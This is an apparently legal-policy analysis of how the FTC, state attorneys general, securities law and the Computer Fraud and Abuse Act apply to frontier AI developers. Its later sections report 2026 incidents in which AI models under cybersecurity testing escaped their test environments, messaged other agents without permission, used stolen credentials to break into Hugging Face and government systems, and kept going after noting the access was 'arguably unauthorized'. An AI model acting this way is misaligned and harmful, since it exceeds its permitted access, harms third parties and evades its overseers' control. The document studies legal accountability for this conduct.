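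A practice can be unfair even if the company was honest about it. Under the three-part test, the actual or likely injury must be substantial, hard for consumers to avoid and not outweighed by benefits. The FTC would weigh the harm against the benefits of the specific practice rather than the whole product, so a model's usefulness to hundreds of millions of people would not by itself defeat a case. If a company skipped a month of safety tests, the relevant benefit would be that customers got the model a month sooner.

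The injured people don't have to be the company's customers, either. In 2021 the FTC banned the maker of SpyFone, an app for secretly monitoring someone else's phone, from the surveillance business. The ban protected the people being monitored. The FTC could use the same reasoning for people harmed by a model they had never used. It would be harder for the FTC to act on the risk of a future catastrophe, because it would need evidence that serious injury was likely, not just possible.

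### Information orders and remedies

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to provide information for industry studies. In September 2025 the commission voted 3–0 to send such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC (2025) asked how they test for harm to children from chatbots that act as companions, both before and after release. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement, enforce their age limits and use personal information from conversations.

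The commission could send frontier developers similar questions about hacking or biological weapons. It would get much of the information Biden demanded under the Defense Production Act, using a power that doesn't expire. But the answers wouldn't give it the authority to stop a release, and these studies can be slow. One on social media companies began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024.

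When the FTC accuses a company, the case usually ends in a consent order, in which the company accepts conditions, often for 20 years, without admitting that it broke the law. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way to get refunds. A company that breaks an existing order faced fines of up to $53,088 per violation in 2025. Congress has also allowed fines for a first violation of some narrower laws, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from children under 13.

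The FTC's most drastic remedy is to make a company delete a model. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled customers about how it used their photos, agreed to destroy facial recognition models trained on those photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with children's data. Losing a frontier model would cost a developer far more than any likely fine. But the FTC seeks deletion on the grounds that a company shouldn't keep what it made from data it had no right to use. A company that lied about its safety tests didn't build its model by lying, so a court probably wouldn't order it to delete the model.

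Orders must also be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable data security without explaining what that meant. An order to "make the model safe" would fail for the same reason, but one to let outside experts run certain tests before each release might survive.

### The FTC's AI record since January 2025

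Most of the agency's AI cases under Trump concern exaggerated advertising. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when tests showed 53% accuracy on ordinary writing. In August it sued Air AI over claims that its software could replace sales staff and earn buyers large sums. Both are ordinary false-advertising cases, and neither company builds frontier models.

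The commission has also undone a Biden-era case against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, including one that drafted customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC argued that this tool's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews, and Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering the service. The two Republican commissioners dissented, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*. On December 22, 2025, with Republicans in control, the commission set the order aside. *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, describes this as the first FTC action to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan, which had asked for a review of past orders.

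In the FTC's announcement, Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection bureau, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner." This is a reasonable criticism of the Rytr case, because an honest customer who dislikes writing could use the tool too. But applied generally, it would rule out much of what Section 5 could do about frontier models, since the worst dangers come from what a few users might do with a product that most people use harmlessly.

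The FTC had narrowed its view of when companies are responsible for customers who misuse their tools, but its July 2026 proposal on accuracy takes a broad view of when companies are responsible for steering their models' answers. Tech Policy Press called the theory "fairly aggressive" for an administration that wants less AI regulation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* contrasts it with earlier cases, which mostly concerned what companies claimed their products could do. The EFF warned that such a vague standard would invite jawboning, in which officials use informal pressure to change what companies publish. Developers that can't tell which answers count as steered have good reason to give in to that pressure.

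### A broken safety promise

Suppose a developer's product page promises eight weeks of outside testing before every release. A competitor then announces a launch date, and the developer releases its next model after one week of testing.

The promise is specific, so the company can't dismiss it as a vague boast that no reasonable customer relies on. "Safety is central to our mission" would be much harder to challenge. Materiality should also be easy to show, because under the 1983 statement the FTC presumes that express claims, and claims about safety, matter to consumers. The company's best defense is that it meant the promise when it made it and later changed its mind, but that works only if it took the promise down. If the page stayed up while customers were subscribing to a model that had been tested for one week, the page was false, whatever the company originally intended.

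So the FTC would have a good case, but it would win little at first. It could get an order against further misrepresentations, with reports and outside assessments to check compliance. It might also get refunds, if it could show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Fines would come only if the company broke the order. Facebook, for example, accepted an FTC order over broken privacy promises in 2012 and paid nothing, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

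The company could also obey the order by promising less. Section 5 prohibits false statements about testing but doesn't require a company to make any statements about it, so after the first big case a cautious lawyer might delete every firm commitment from the company's website. California's SB 53 limits this option for large developers by requiring them to publish a safety plan.

Promises that ordinary customers never see are harder to enforce. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Florida alleges that the company pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on the risk that AI might betray humanity, then gave the team 1% to 2%, mostly on its oldest chips. OpenAI could answer that the pledge covered only the computing power it had secured when it made the announcement, and that it had given itself four years to fulfill the pledge. A more basic difficulty is that hardly anyone subscribes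 to a chatbot because of how the company allocates its computing power. The pledge might have mattered more to investors or to researchers who took jobs there.

### What state attorneys general can do

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and most also ban unfair ones. These laws often resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act, but they let an attorney general seek fines for a first violation. Florida allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, including those where the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. California's usual maximum is $2,500 per violation.

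Florida's definition of unfairness is also wider than the federal one. Its courts have applied the three-part test, but have also accepted that a practice is unfair if it "offends established public policy" and is immoral, unethical or substantially injurious. In 1994 Congress stopped the FTC from relying mainly on public policy, so Florida's lawyers can make moral arguments that the FTC's lawyers can't.

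California and Delaware have an unusual additional power over OpenAI because the company began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025 the two states let it restructure its business on several conditions, including two about safety. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model, and the directors of the business must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety questions. These conditions are close to a safety rule for a frontier developer, but they apply only to OpenAI.

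### The multistate and California inquiries

Forty-two attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on June 11, 2026. The figure of 42 comes from press reports, and New York's part is the best documented. On June 12, the same day that Commerce cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5, New York served OpenAI with a subpoena. It demanded documents on:

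- advertising, and how the company attracts and keeps users
- consumer and health data
- the treatment of minors and older people
- deep-learning models
- internal policies

OpenAI said that it took the concerns "seriously" and was cooperating. Most of these topics are familiar from investigations of social media companies, but the demands about models and internal policies could also produce records of safety testing. The investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing by OpenAI, and some of the states may drop out before anyone files a case. But its scale makes a settlement more attractive, because a company would much rather negotiate one agreement than fight dozens of lawsuits under slightly different laws.

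California's attorney general is separately inquiring into unauthorized access to computers by AI agents. The state's consumer law treats any unlawful business act as unfair competition. If an agent's intrusion broke a hacking law, the attorney general could therefore sue the developer for unfair competition and would need to meet only the civil standard of proof.

### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

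Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. The ten civil counts include unfair practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. His office said in its announcement that it is also conducting a criminal investigation of the company.

Many of the allegations concern teenagers, self-harm and violence, but some are about how OpenAI prepares its models for release. Uthmeier alleges that in 2024 the company moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a competing Google release, tested the model for one week when it needed months, and ignored staff who asked for more time. He also alleges that Altman personally overruled them. Florida took many of the allegations from press interviews with former employees, who would have to repeat them under oath.

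Uthmeier wants to hold Altman personally liable and has spoken of penalties of "potentially up to billions of dollars," according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Penalties of $10,000 per willful violation would reach a billion dollars after 100,000 violations. ChatGPT must have more users than that in Florida, so the total would depend on whether a judge counted every user, every misleading advertisement or every unsafe design decision as a violation.

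OpenAI first tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that Florida's claims raised a federal question because they relied on COPPA, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida's lawyers had prepared for this by alleging that breaking COPPA was an unfair practice under state law, although they could have enforced COPPA directly. In September the federal court sent the case back to state court, as reported in Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). It found that it had no jurisdiction and that "complete preemption" did not apply. That rule covers the few subjects on which federal law replaces state claims so fully that courts treat them as federal from the start. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue that federal law or the Constitution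 limits what Florida can do.

On September 28 Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI until the case ends. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants the court to stop the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. That request was not in the June complaint. The injunction would also bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT, and stop the chatbot from using first-person language or prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

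As evidence, Florida's lawyers cited several intrusions by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 and an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

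By early December no ruling on the motion had been reported.

### Whether a state court could halt development nationwide

A national halt may be possible. An injunction binds the company itself, so a judge with jurisdiction over OpenAI can sometimes give it orders about its conduct outside the state. Florida courts have jurisdiction in this case because OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Floridians and Uthmeier's claims arise from those sales.

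That is also the request's main weakness. Florida's consumer law covers "trade or commerce," which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something. Training a model in a Texas data center is none of these. Uthmeier could reply that the complaint lists "designing" a dangerous product without adequate safety testing as an unfair practice. He could also argue that training is the first step toward selling a model in Florida, but a company may never release a model it trains.

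The Constitution creates a further difficulty. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996) the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a carmaker to change its lawful conduct in other states. Training a model without outside checks is lawful in most of the country. Uthmeier's lawyers could cite the 2023 pork case, but there California controlled only what entered its own market. A ban on training in Texas looks more like an order to pig farms in Iowa.

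Uthmeier's most original argument is that OpenAI wants to be stopped. Florida's lawyers wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This misstates OpenAI's position, because Altman had endorsed a slowdown for the whole industry, and the company's spokesperson answered the motion by asking for policies that cover "the entire AI industry." An order against OpenAI alone would send its customers to Google and Anthropic without making those companies' models any safer. OpenAI had also paused training on its most capable models until it improved its safeguards. The pause shows that the company could survive a temporary halt, but it also makes an emergency order less necessary.

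A Florida judge is therefore unlikely to order a national halt, and an appeals court would probably suspend such an order quickly. A narrower order is more likely to be issued and to survive appeal. The judge could bar OpenAI from offering new models in Florida until an outside laboratory had tested them, or from calling ChatGPT safe for teenagers without evidence. If testing were required, OpenAI might find it simpler to have every model tested than to keep a separate product for one state, and the order would then affect its practice nationwide.

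### What changes when a company sells shares

OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially for its first public share sale days before news of the multistate investigation broke, Stan reported. A company that sells shares to the public has to give the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a registration statement describing its business and main risks. SEC staff read drafts and ask questions, and the company can't complete the sale until the statement takes effect. The SEC can therefore delay a sale that an AI developer badly wants for a few weeks or months while it asks about safety disclosures.

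Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover their losses if a company's final registration statement was false or misleading about something material, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. If a developer raised $60 billion and its shares lost a third of their value when investors learned that it had hidden a serious accident, it could owe up to $20 billion, less any part of the fall it could show had other causes. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they checked the facts carefully, which gives them a reason to question the company's engineers.

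Fraud rules also apply to private fundraising, though investors in those cases have to prove intent or serious recklessness. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with taking more than $40 million from investors by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers were making by hand. Willfully lying in a registration statement carries up to five years in prison, and other securities fraud carries up to 20.

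The most likely mistake for frontier developers is to describe something that has already happened as only a risk. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had done so. It paid the SEC $100 million in 2019. An AI company would make the same mistake if it warned investors that its agents "could" enter other people's systems without permission while its staff were investigating cases in which the agents had already done so.

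New York's attorney general can also use the Martin Act, a 1921 state law that allows civil cases over misleading statements to investors without proof of intent, and also allows criminal cases. The law gives New York a second reason to read the internal policies it demanded from OpenAI. But risk disclosures are difficult to bring cases over. In 2019 New York lost a Martin Act trial over what Exxon had told investors about the future costs of climate regulation, because the judge found no proof that the company had misled them. The SEC has also made it easier for companies to avoid private lawsuits. In September 2025 it said it would no longer hold up a share sale because a company requires its investors to use arbitration instead of going to court.

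Securities law protects people who buy shares. Anthropic's warning to prospective investors about existential risks may well satisfy its duty to disclose those risks, and securities law does not then require the company to reduce them.

### Speed, penalties and catastrophic risk

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make developers "liable for what they build and generate." According to *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026), he complained that frontier labs were instead asking for liability shields, or for antitrust exemptions so that they could coordinate on safety. Consumer and securities law already provide some of that liability, but how well they suit the worst risks varies considerably.

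| Power | Speed | Size of penalty | Fit with catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC information orders | Weeks to issue, sometimes years to report | Daily fines for refusing to answer | Good for learning about a danger, but can't stop a release |
| FTC cases under Section 5 | Months to years | Usually no fine at first; up to billions for breaking an order | Good if a company lied about safety, weak if it promised nothing |
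| State consumer law | Days for a subpoena, weeks or months for a temporary injunction, years for a trial | Fines from the first violation, up to $10,000 each in Florida | Broader than Section 5, but a state can't easily control training elsewhere |
| Charity law (OpenAI only) | Immediate, if the company keeps to its 2025 conditions | Court orders | Good, because a safety committee can stop a release |
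| Securities law | Before a share sale, weeks; afterwards, years | Investors' losses, and prison for willful fraud | Brings risks into the open but doesn't reduce them |

These powers all work much more slowly than the Commerce letter that took Fable 5 offline in an evening. But a judge reviews the evidence, the company can answer it, and a state attorney general can act even if the White House would prefer to leave the company alone. These powers also deter developers before anyone sues, because a developer's lawyers can see in advance how much the company might have to pay.

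The investigations may matter most for the documents they uncover. An engineer's email warning that a model was breaking into other systems would help Florida prove negligence and investors prove that a risk factor was misleading. It would also help a prosecutor, who has to prove what the company knew.

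## Criminal liability when a company's AI system breaks into computers

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organizations' computers, mostly during tests of the models' hacking skills. A person who did the same on purpose could go to prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It is less clear whether the companies are liable, because the act punishes people who mean to get into a computer they have no right to use, and nobody at these companies seems to have meant to do that.

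### How a company can commit a crime

A company acts and learns things only through people, so courts need rules for deciding whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. Courts developed the basic rule from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad whose managers had given a sugar company illegal rebates on its shipments. Under this rule, an employer is guilty of an employee's crime if the employee committed it as part of the job and at least partly to benefit the employer.

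A company usually can't defend itself by showing that it had forbidden the crime. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction after a purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier, even though his superiors had told him not to.

American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so an AI agent isn't an employee in this sense. A company can commit a crime with a tool, but the tool has no guilty mind that a court could attribute to the company.

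Courts can sometimes treat a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by cashing several smaller checks at once, and the bank didn't file the reports that federal law requires for large cash transactions. The appeals court in Boston let the jury combine what different employees knew about the withdrawals and the rule. Other courts have been more cautious about this "collective knowledge" doctrine. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit threw out a civil fraud verdict against a defense contractor because the jury might have found a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge.

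Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. The leading case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), was a civil patent dispute. A manufacturer had copied the design of a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowing about the patent. It held that willful blindness applies only if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, and that recklessness is not enough.

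Executives can be personally guilty of some offenses because of their position. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a large supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to. Courts apply this rule mainly to food, drug and other public health laws, some of which require no guilty mind. The CFAA is not one of these laws, so a jury couldn't convict Altman or Amodei under it merely for running their companies.

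### Fines, deferred prosecution and monitors

The maximum fine for a company convicted of a federal felony is usually $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. If an intrusion cost its victims $20 million, the maximum would be $40 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A conviction can do more damage than the fine, because the company can lose federal contracts and customers. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002, and the Supreme Court did not overturn the conviction until 2005.

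Partly to avoid such collapses, prosecutors often offer large companies a deferred prosecution agreement. They file a charge but suspend it, typically for about three years, while the company pays a penalty, cooperates and changes its practices. If the company keeps to the terms, they drop the charge. They can also require the company to pay for a monitor, an independent expert who checks the changes and reports to the government. Plea agreements can require monitors too. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP pleaded guilty, agreed to pay $4 billion and accepted two monitors, one of them for drilling safety.

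A monitor at an AI developer could read test records and inspect the barriers around its models. The September 2026 accord gives no official the power to do either. But prosecutors get companies to accept monitors by threatening a trial they might win, and a company that expects to be acquitted has little reason to agree. The Justice Department has also become less keen on monitors. In May 2025 its Criminal Division told prosecutors to use them only where necessary and to keep the cost in proportion.

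An agreement's strength also depends on how willing the department is to enforce it. Boeing signed one in 2021 after two crashes of its 737 Max killed 346 people. In 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken it, but a year later it dropped the prosecution in return for a new settlement.

### What the companies reported

The most serious known case is the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July the company was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models were supposed to stay in isolated test environments, but they got onto the internet and shared discoveries with one another without permission. From July 10, they used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems and look for answers to the test.

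OpenAI's models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19. The company connected its models to the break-in the next day and disclosed this on July 21.

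OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents. On July 5 the company opened a security investigation after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. It repaired the service and resumed testing, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet. OpenAI reported that the leaders of the July 5 response hadn't understood the significance of what the team saw in May.

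Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organizations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments. In the worst case, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic found the incidents on July 23 and 24, notified the organizations on July 27 and published its report on July 30. Neither of the two organizations it had made contact with by then had noticed anything. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in a batch of records its first search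 had missed.

Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error, like the one in Anthropic's tests, whereas OpenAI's models had to break out of their test environment. Meta promised to publish a full account after its investigation, according to Fortune (2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026).

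Several later disclosures involved governments. In June, OpenAI's models, looking for answers to test questions about Australia, got into non-public files in a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI discovered this in August but told Australian officials only on September 10, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Altman to complain about the delay. OpenAI found no evidence that the models had read patient records, and it apologized. On October 2 it disclosed another June incident, in which a model collected unpublished fire statistics from an agency in New South Wales.

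A week later, Anthropic reported that Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it shouldn't have and bypassed restrictions on public data. Some of the affected websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case a model sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic had notified each agency and briefed the White House, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

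### Access, authorization and damage

The simplest CFAA offense requires that someone intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The computer must also be a "protected computer," which includes practically any machine on the internet, even one in Australia if its use affects American commerce. Other offenses in the act add requirements such as damage or an intent to defraud.

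Access is easy to show in the Hugging Face case because software on OpenAI's machines ran commands on someone else's servers and copied files. OpenAI could argue that its models did this rather than the company, but it chose to run the models, and people ordinarily commit computer crimes by running programs.

Authorization is nearly as easy to settle. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared it to a gate that is either up or down. Someone who uses another person's password to get into a computer has no authorization, even if the password's owner carelessly left it on a public website.

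Some of the cases involving government agencies are harder to prosecute. The New South Wales agency offered its fire records through an online service, and OpenAI's model queried it in ways that "went beyond its intended use." In 2022 a federal appeals court found that collecting information from web pages open to anyone probably doesn't violate the CFAA. A prosecutor would need to show that the model got around a real barrier and didn't just send an unusual query. OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had used government websites in ways "they were not authorised to." That admission would help a prosecutor, but it doesn't settle what the CFAA means by authorization.

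Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity shows that courts can apply these rules to agents. Perplexity's AI browser logged in to Amazon with customers' permission and shopped for them, and continued after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. A judge found that Amazon would probably succeed on some of its claims. But Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points out that the ruling depended largely on Amazon's explicit refusal, which left Perplexity's staff in no doubt about what their product was doing. Perplexity appealed, and the judge's order was on hold as of July 2026.

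Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying a file may not count, but running unwanted code on dozens of servers probably does. The damage offenses are usually felonies only if the victims' losses reach $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating an intrusion counts toward that. Hugging Face must have spent more than $5,000 working out what happened.

### Intent

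Every element so far concerns what happened on the computers. A case against a developer would probably fail on the intent requirement, which depends on what someone was thinking.

Congress originally made it a crime to access a computer "knowingly" without authorization. In 1986 it changed the word to "intentionally" in several offenses to exclude people who get into a system by mistake or through carelessness. Justice Department rules also require prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized "at the time of the defendant's conduct" (Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026).

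OpenAI's staff intended the models to break into computers, but only the targets inside the test. In criminal law, intent can transfer from one victim to another, so a man who shoots at his enemy and kills a bystander is still a murderer. But the original intent must be criminal, and OpenAI had every right to attack its own test machines. Similarly, someone who shoots at a paper target and hits a passer-by may have been reckless, but never intended to shoot anyone.

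*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, cites older cases as further support for a prosecution. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that spread across the early internet and crashed computers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to cause damage. In a 2021 civil case, a judge let a car owner sue Porsche over a remote software update that had harmed the car's electronics.

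Both cases show that a defendant can be liable for unintended damage. They don't help much with unintended access, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche deliberately sent its update to its customers' cars. A closer comparison would be a student whose program escaped from a locked laboratory, but neither court had to decide such a case.

Another federal statute makes it a crime to willfully cause an act that would be an offense if the defendant had done it directly. It would cover a company that told an AI agent to steal a competitor's files, and the company couldn't avoid liability by blaming the software. But because the statute requires willfulness, prosecutors would face the same problem as before when nobody wanted the act to happen.

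### The agents as if they were employees

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in late September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the accounts of the July break-in, they would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt."

The evidence for this is unusually good because the agents wrote down their reasoning as they worked. Prosecutors rarely have such a clear record of a human hacker's thinking. OpenAI published a passage in which one agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential. The agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," and then pointed to the goal of solving the task. In the worst of Anthropic's cases, Claude recognized in all four runs that its target was a real company and never stopped for that reason.

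The company would also be guilty if an employee wrote such notes. The employee would have been doing an assigned job, partly to produce test results for the company, and under the rule applied to Hilton, the company would be liable even though it had forbidden the method.

Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department unit that advises on computer crime, disagreed that this is enough. He told Johnson he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current law. He also doubted that rewriting it would help, since computer crime laws are meant to apply to any technology.

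Bailey is probably right about the law. Ohm's substitution changes the most important fact by adding a person who knew the access was unauthorized and went ahead. Without that person, a court would have to find a guilty mind in the software and attribute it to the company, which no court has done. Judges are also supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, expects that an agent's intentions will be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies," according to Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*.

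Ohm's comparison still suggests that a company could reduce its criminal exposure by replacing staff with software. The company is criminally responsible if a person hacks someone to do a job it assigned, but it may not be if an AI agent does the same. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article that preceded the intrusions, warned that capable agents would do things that would be illegal if humans did them. Federal criminal law has no equivalent to California's civil rule, which partly closes this gap. Under that rule, Alston & Bird notes, a company generally can't avoid paying for harm solely because its AI acted on its own.

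### Whether repetition turns ignorance into knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises companies on AI, argues that only the first company whose AI system breaks into computers could plead ignorance. After the second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju says, everyone knows what the models can do, so any further intrusion is at least knowing.

The order in which the intrusions happened makes this hard to apply to the 2026 cases, because the companies found most of them long afterward:

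| Developer | Systems entered | When it happened | When the developer found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One outside organization | January | August |
| Anthropic | Three organizations | From April | July |
| OpenAI | Australian Medicare portal | June | August |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | July |

Anthropic's incident happened first, in January, but the company learned nothing from it until August. When OpenAI's models got into the Medicare portal in June, no developer had publicly reported an intrusion of this kind. Every case in the table began before OpenAI's disclosure of July 21. Kajunju's argument is therefore weak when applied to these intrusions and much stronger for any that began after July.

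The first time a developer's tests cause an intrusion, it can truthfully say it had no idea this could happen, unless its own staff had seen warning signs. OpenAI had seen some in May. Under *Bank of New England*, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew both what the May team had seen and what the July leaders knew about the restarted tests. But together they knew only that agents could reach the internet, which falls short of knowing that the agents would break into Hugging Face.

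By the second intrusion, the developer knows its models can break into computers. If it fixed the fault it had found and the models then got out another way, the developer took a risk but tried to control it. A jury might call that careless, but would have trouble finding that anyone knew the second break-in was coming.

The fifth is different if the developer has changed nothing. Anthropic's review found about one incident for every 47,000 runs. A company that made another 141,000 runs under the same conditions should expect about three more incidents, and would have roughly a 5% chance of having none. The estimate is crude because the runs weren't alike and the first search missed some records, but it shows how a rare accident becomes nearly certain if a company repeats the same test often enough.

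Even then, the developer would know only that the model would break into some system, not which one or when. Criminal law generally treats that differently from knowing that a particular intrusion will happen. A construction company building ten skyscrapers may be almost sure that someone will die in the process, but it isn't guilty of murder when someone does. The main CFAA offenses also require intentional access, so knowledge alone isn't enough.

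The clearest effect of repeated break-ins is to make a company's excuses less believable. If executives read the July reports and then told staff not to check the company's own test records for fear of what they might find, a prosecutor could argue willful blindness. Anthropic instead searched its records and published the results. A jury could also infer that a company that left a known flaw unfixed through five break-ins was content with what its models obtained. That would be evidence of intent, but it would have to rest on emails and meetings, not just the number of incidents.

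### Whether recklessness is enough

A person is reckless if they know about a substantial and unjustified risk and take it anyway. Recklessness describes some of the 2026 conduct better than intent does. OpenAI tested strong hacking models with reduced safeguards, kept an indirect link to the internet, and restarted the tests days after a security incident. Before restarting, it removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system. The tests also have value, because developers need to know how dangerous a model is before they release it. A jury could reasonably find that OpenAI was or was not reckless. Anthropic's failure looks more like ordinary negligence, since it believed its models were offline.

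One provision of the CFAA punishes a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage." Cohen and colleagues conclude that a company that disables safeguards while leaving a model connected to outside networks could face charges under it.

Their reading stretches the provision, because recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access itself must be intentional. The provision therefore doesn't cover a company that was merely reckless in letting its AI system break into a computer. A neighboring provision requires no fault about the damage, but it also requires intentional access, so no offense of unauthorized access in the CFAA can rest on recklessness alone.

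The act also lets victims sue, but only over a violation of its terms, so a civil claim under it faces the same obstacle. Ordinary negligence law fits these cases better. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to someone who keeps a tiger without a lock on the cage. If the tiger escapes, its owner has to pay for the injuries, whatever the owner intended. A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), similarly seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' conduct. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

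Congress has made carelessness a crime in other dangerous industries, but no similar law covers AI testing. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, negligently discharging pollution can be a federal offense, and BP's guilty plea included such a charge.

Cohen and colleagues also advise companies to record why they turned off a safeguard, how they planned to contain the model and who approved it. This is sensible because a record can show that a company took the risk seriously. But it can also show that the company knew about the risk, so it protects only companies that act on what they write down.

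### Federal prosecution policy

Trump's June 2 order prioritizes hacking cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into or damage someone else's computer. This expressly includes people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) emphasize in their summary that the order relies on existing statutes.

The order's wording fits a criminal who sends an agent to rob a bank's customers much better than it fits a developer whose agent escaped, since the developer didn't use the agent to get into anyone's computer. Trump signed the order before any developer had disclosed an intrusion. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the order helped create criminal exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago," but an executive order can't create a new crime.

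Senior officials have said little to suggest that they want to prosecute developers. At a congressional hearing in September, FBI director Kash Patel told Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act." That standard would exclude all the companies that have disclosed intrusions so far. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, saying, "If anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that."

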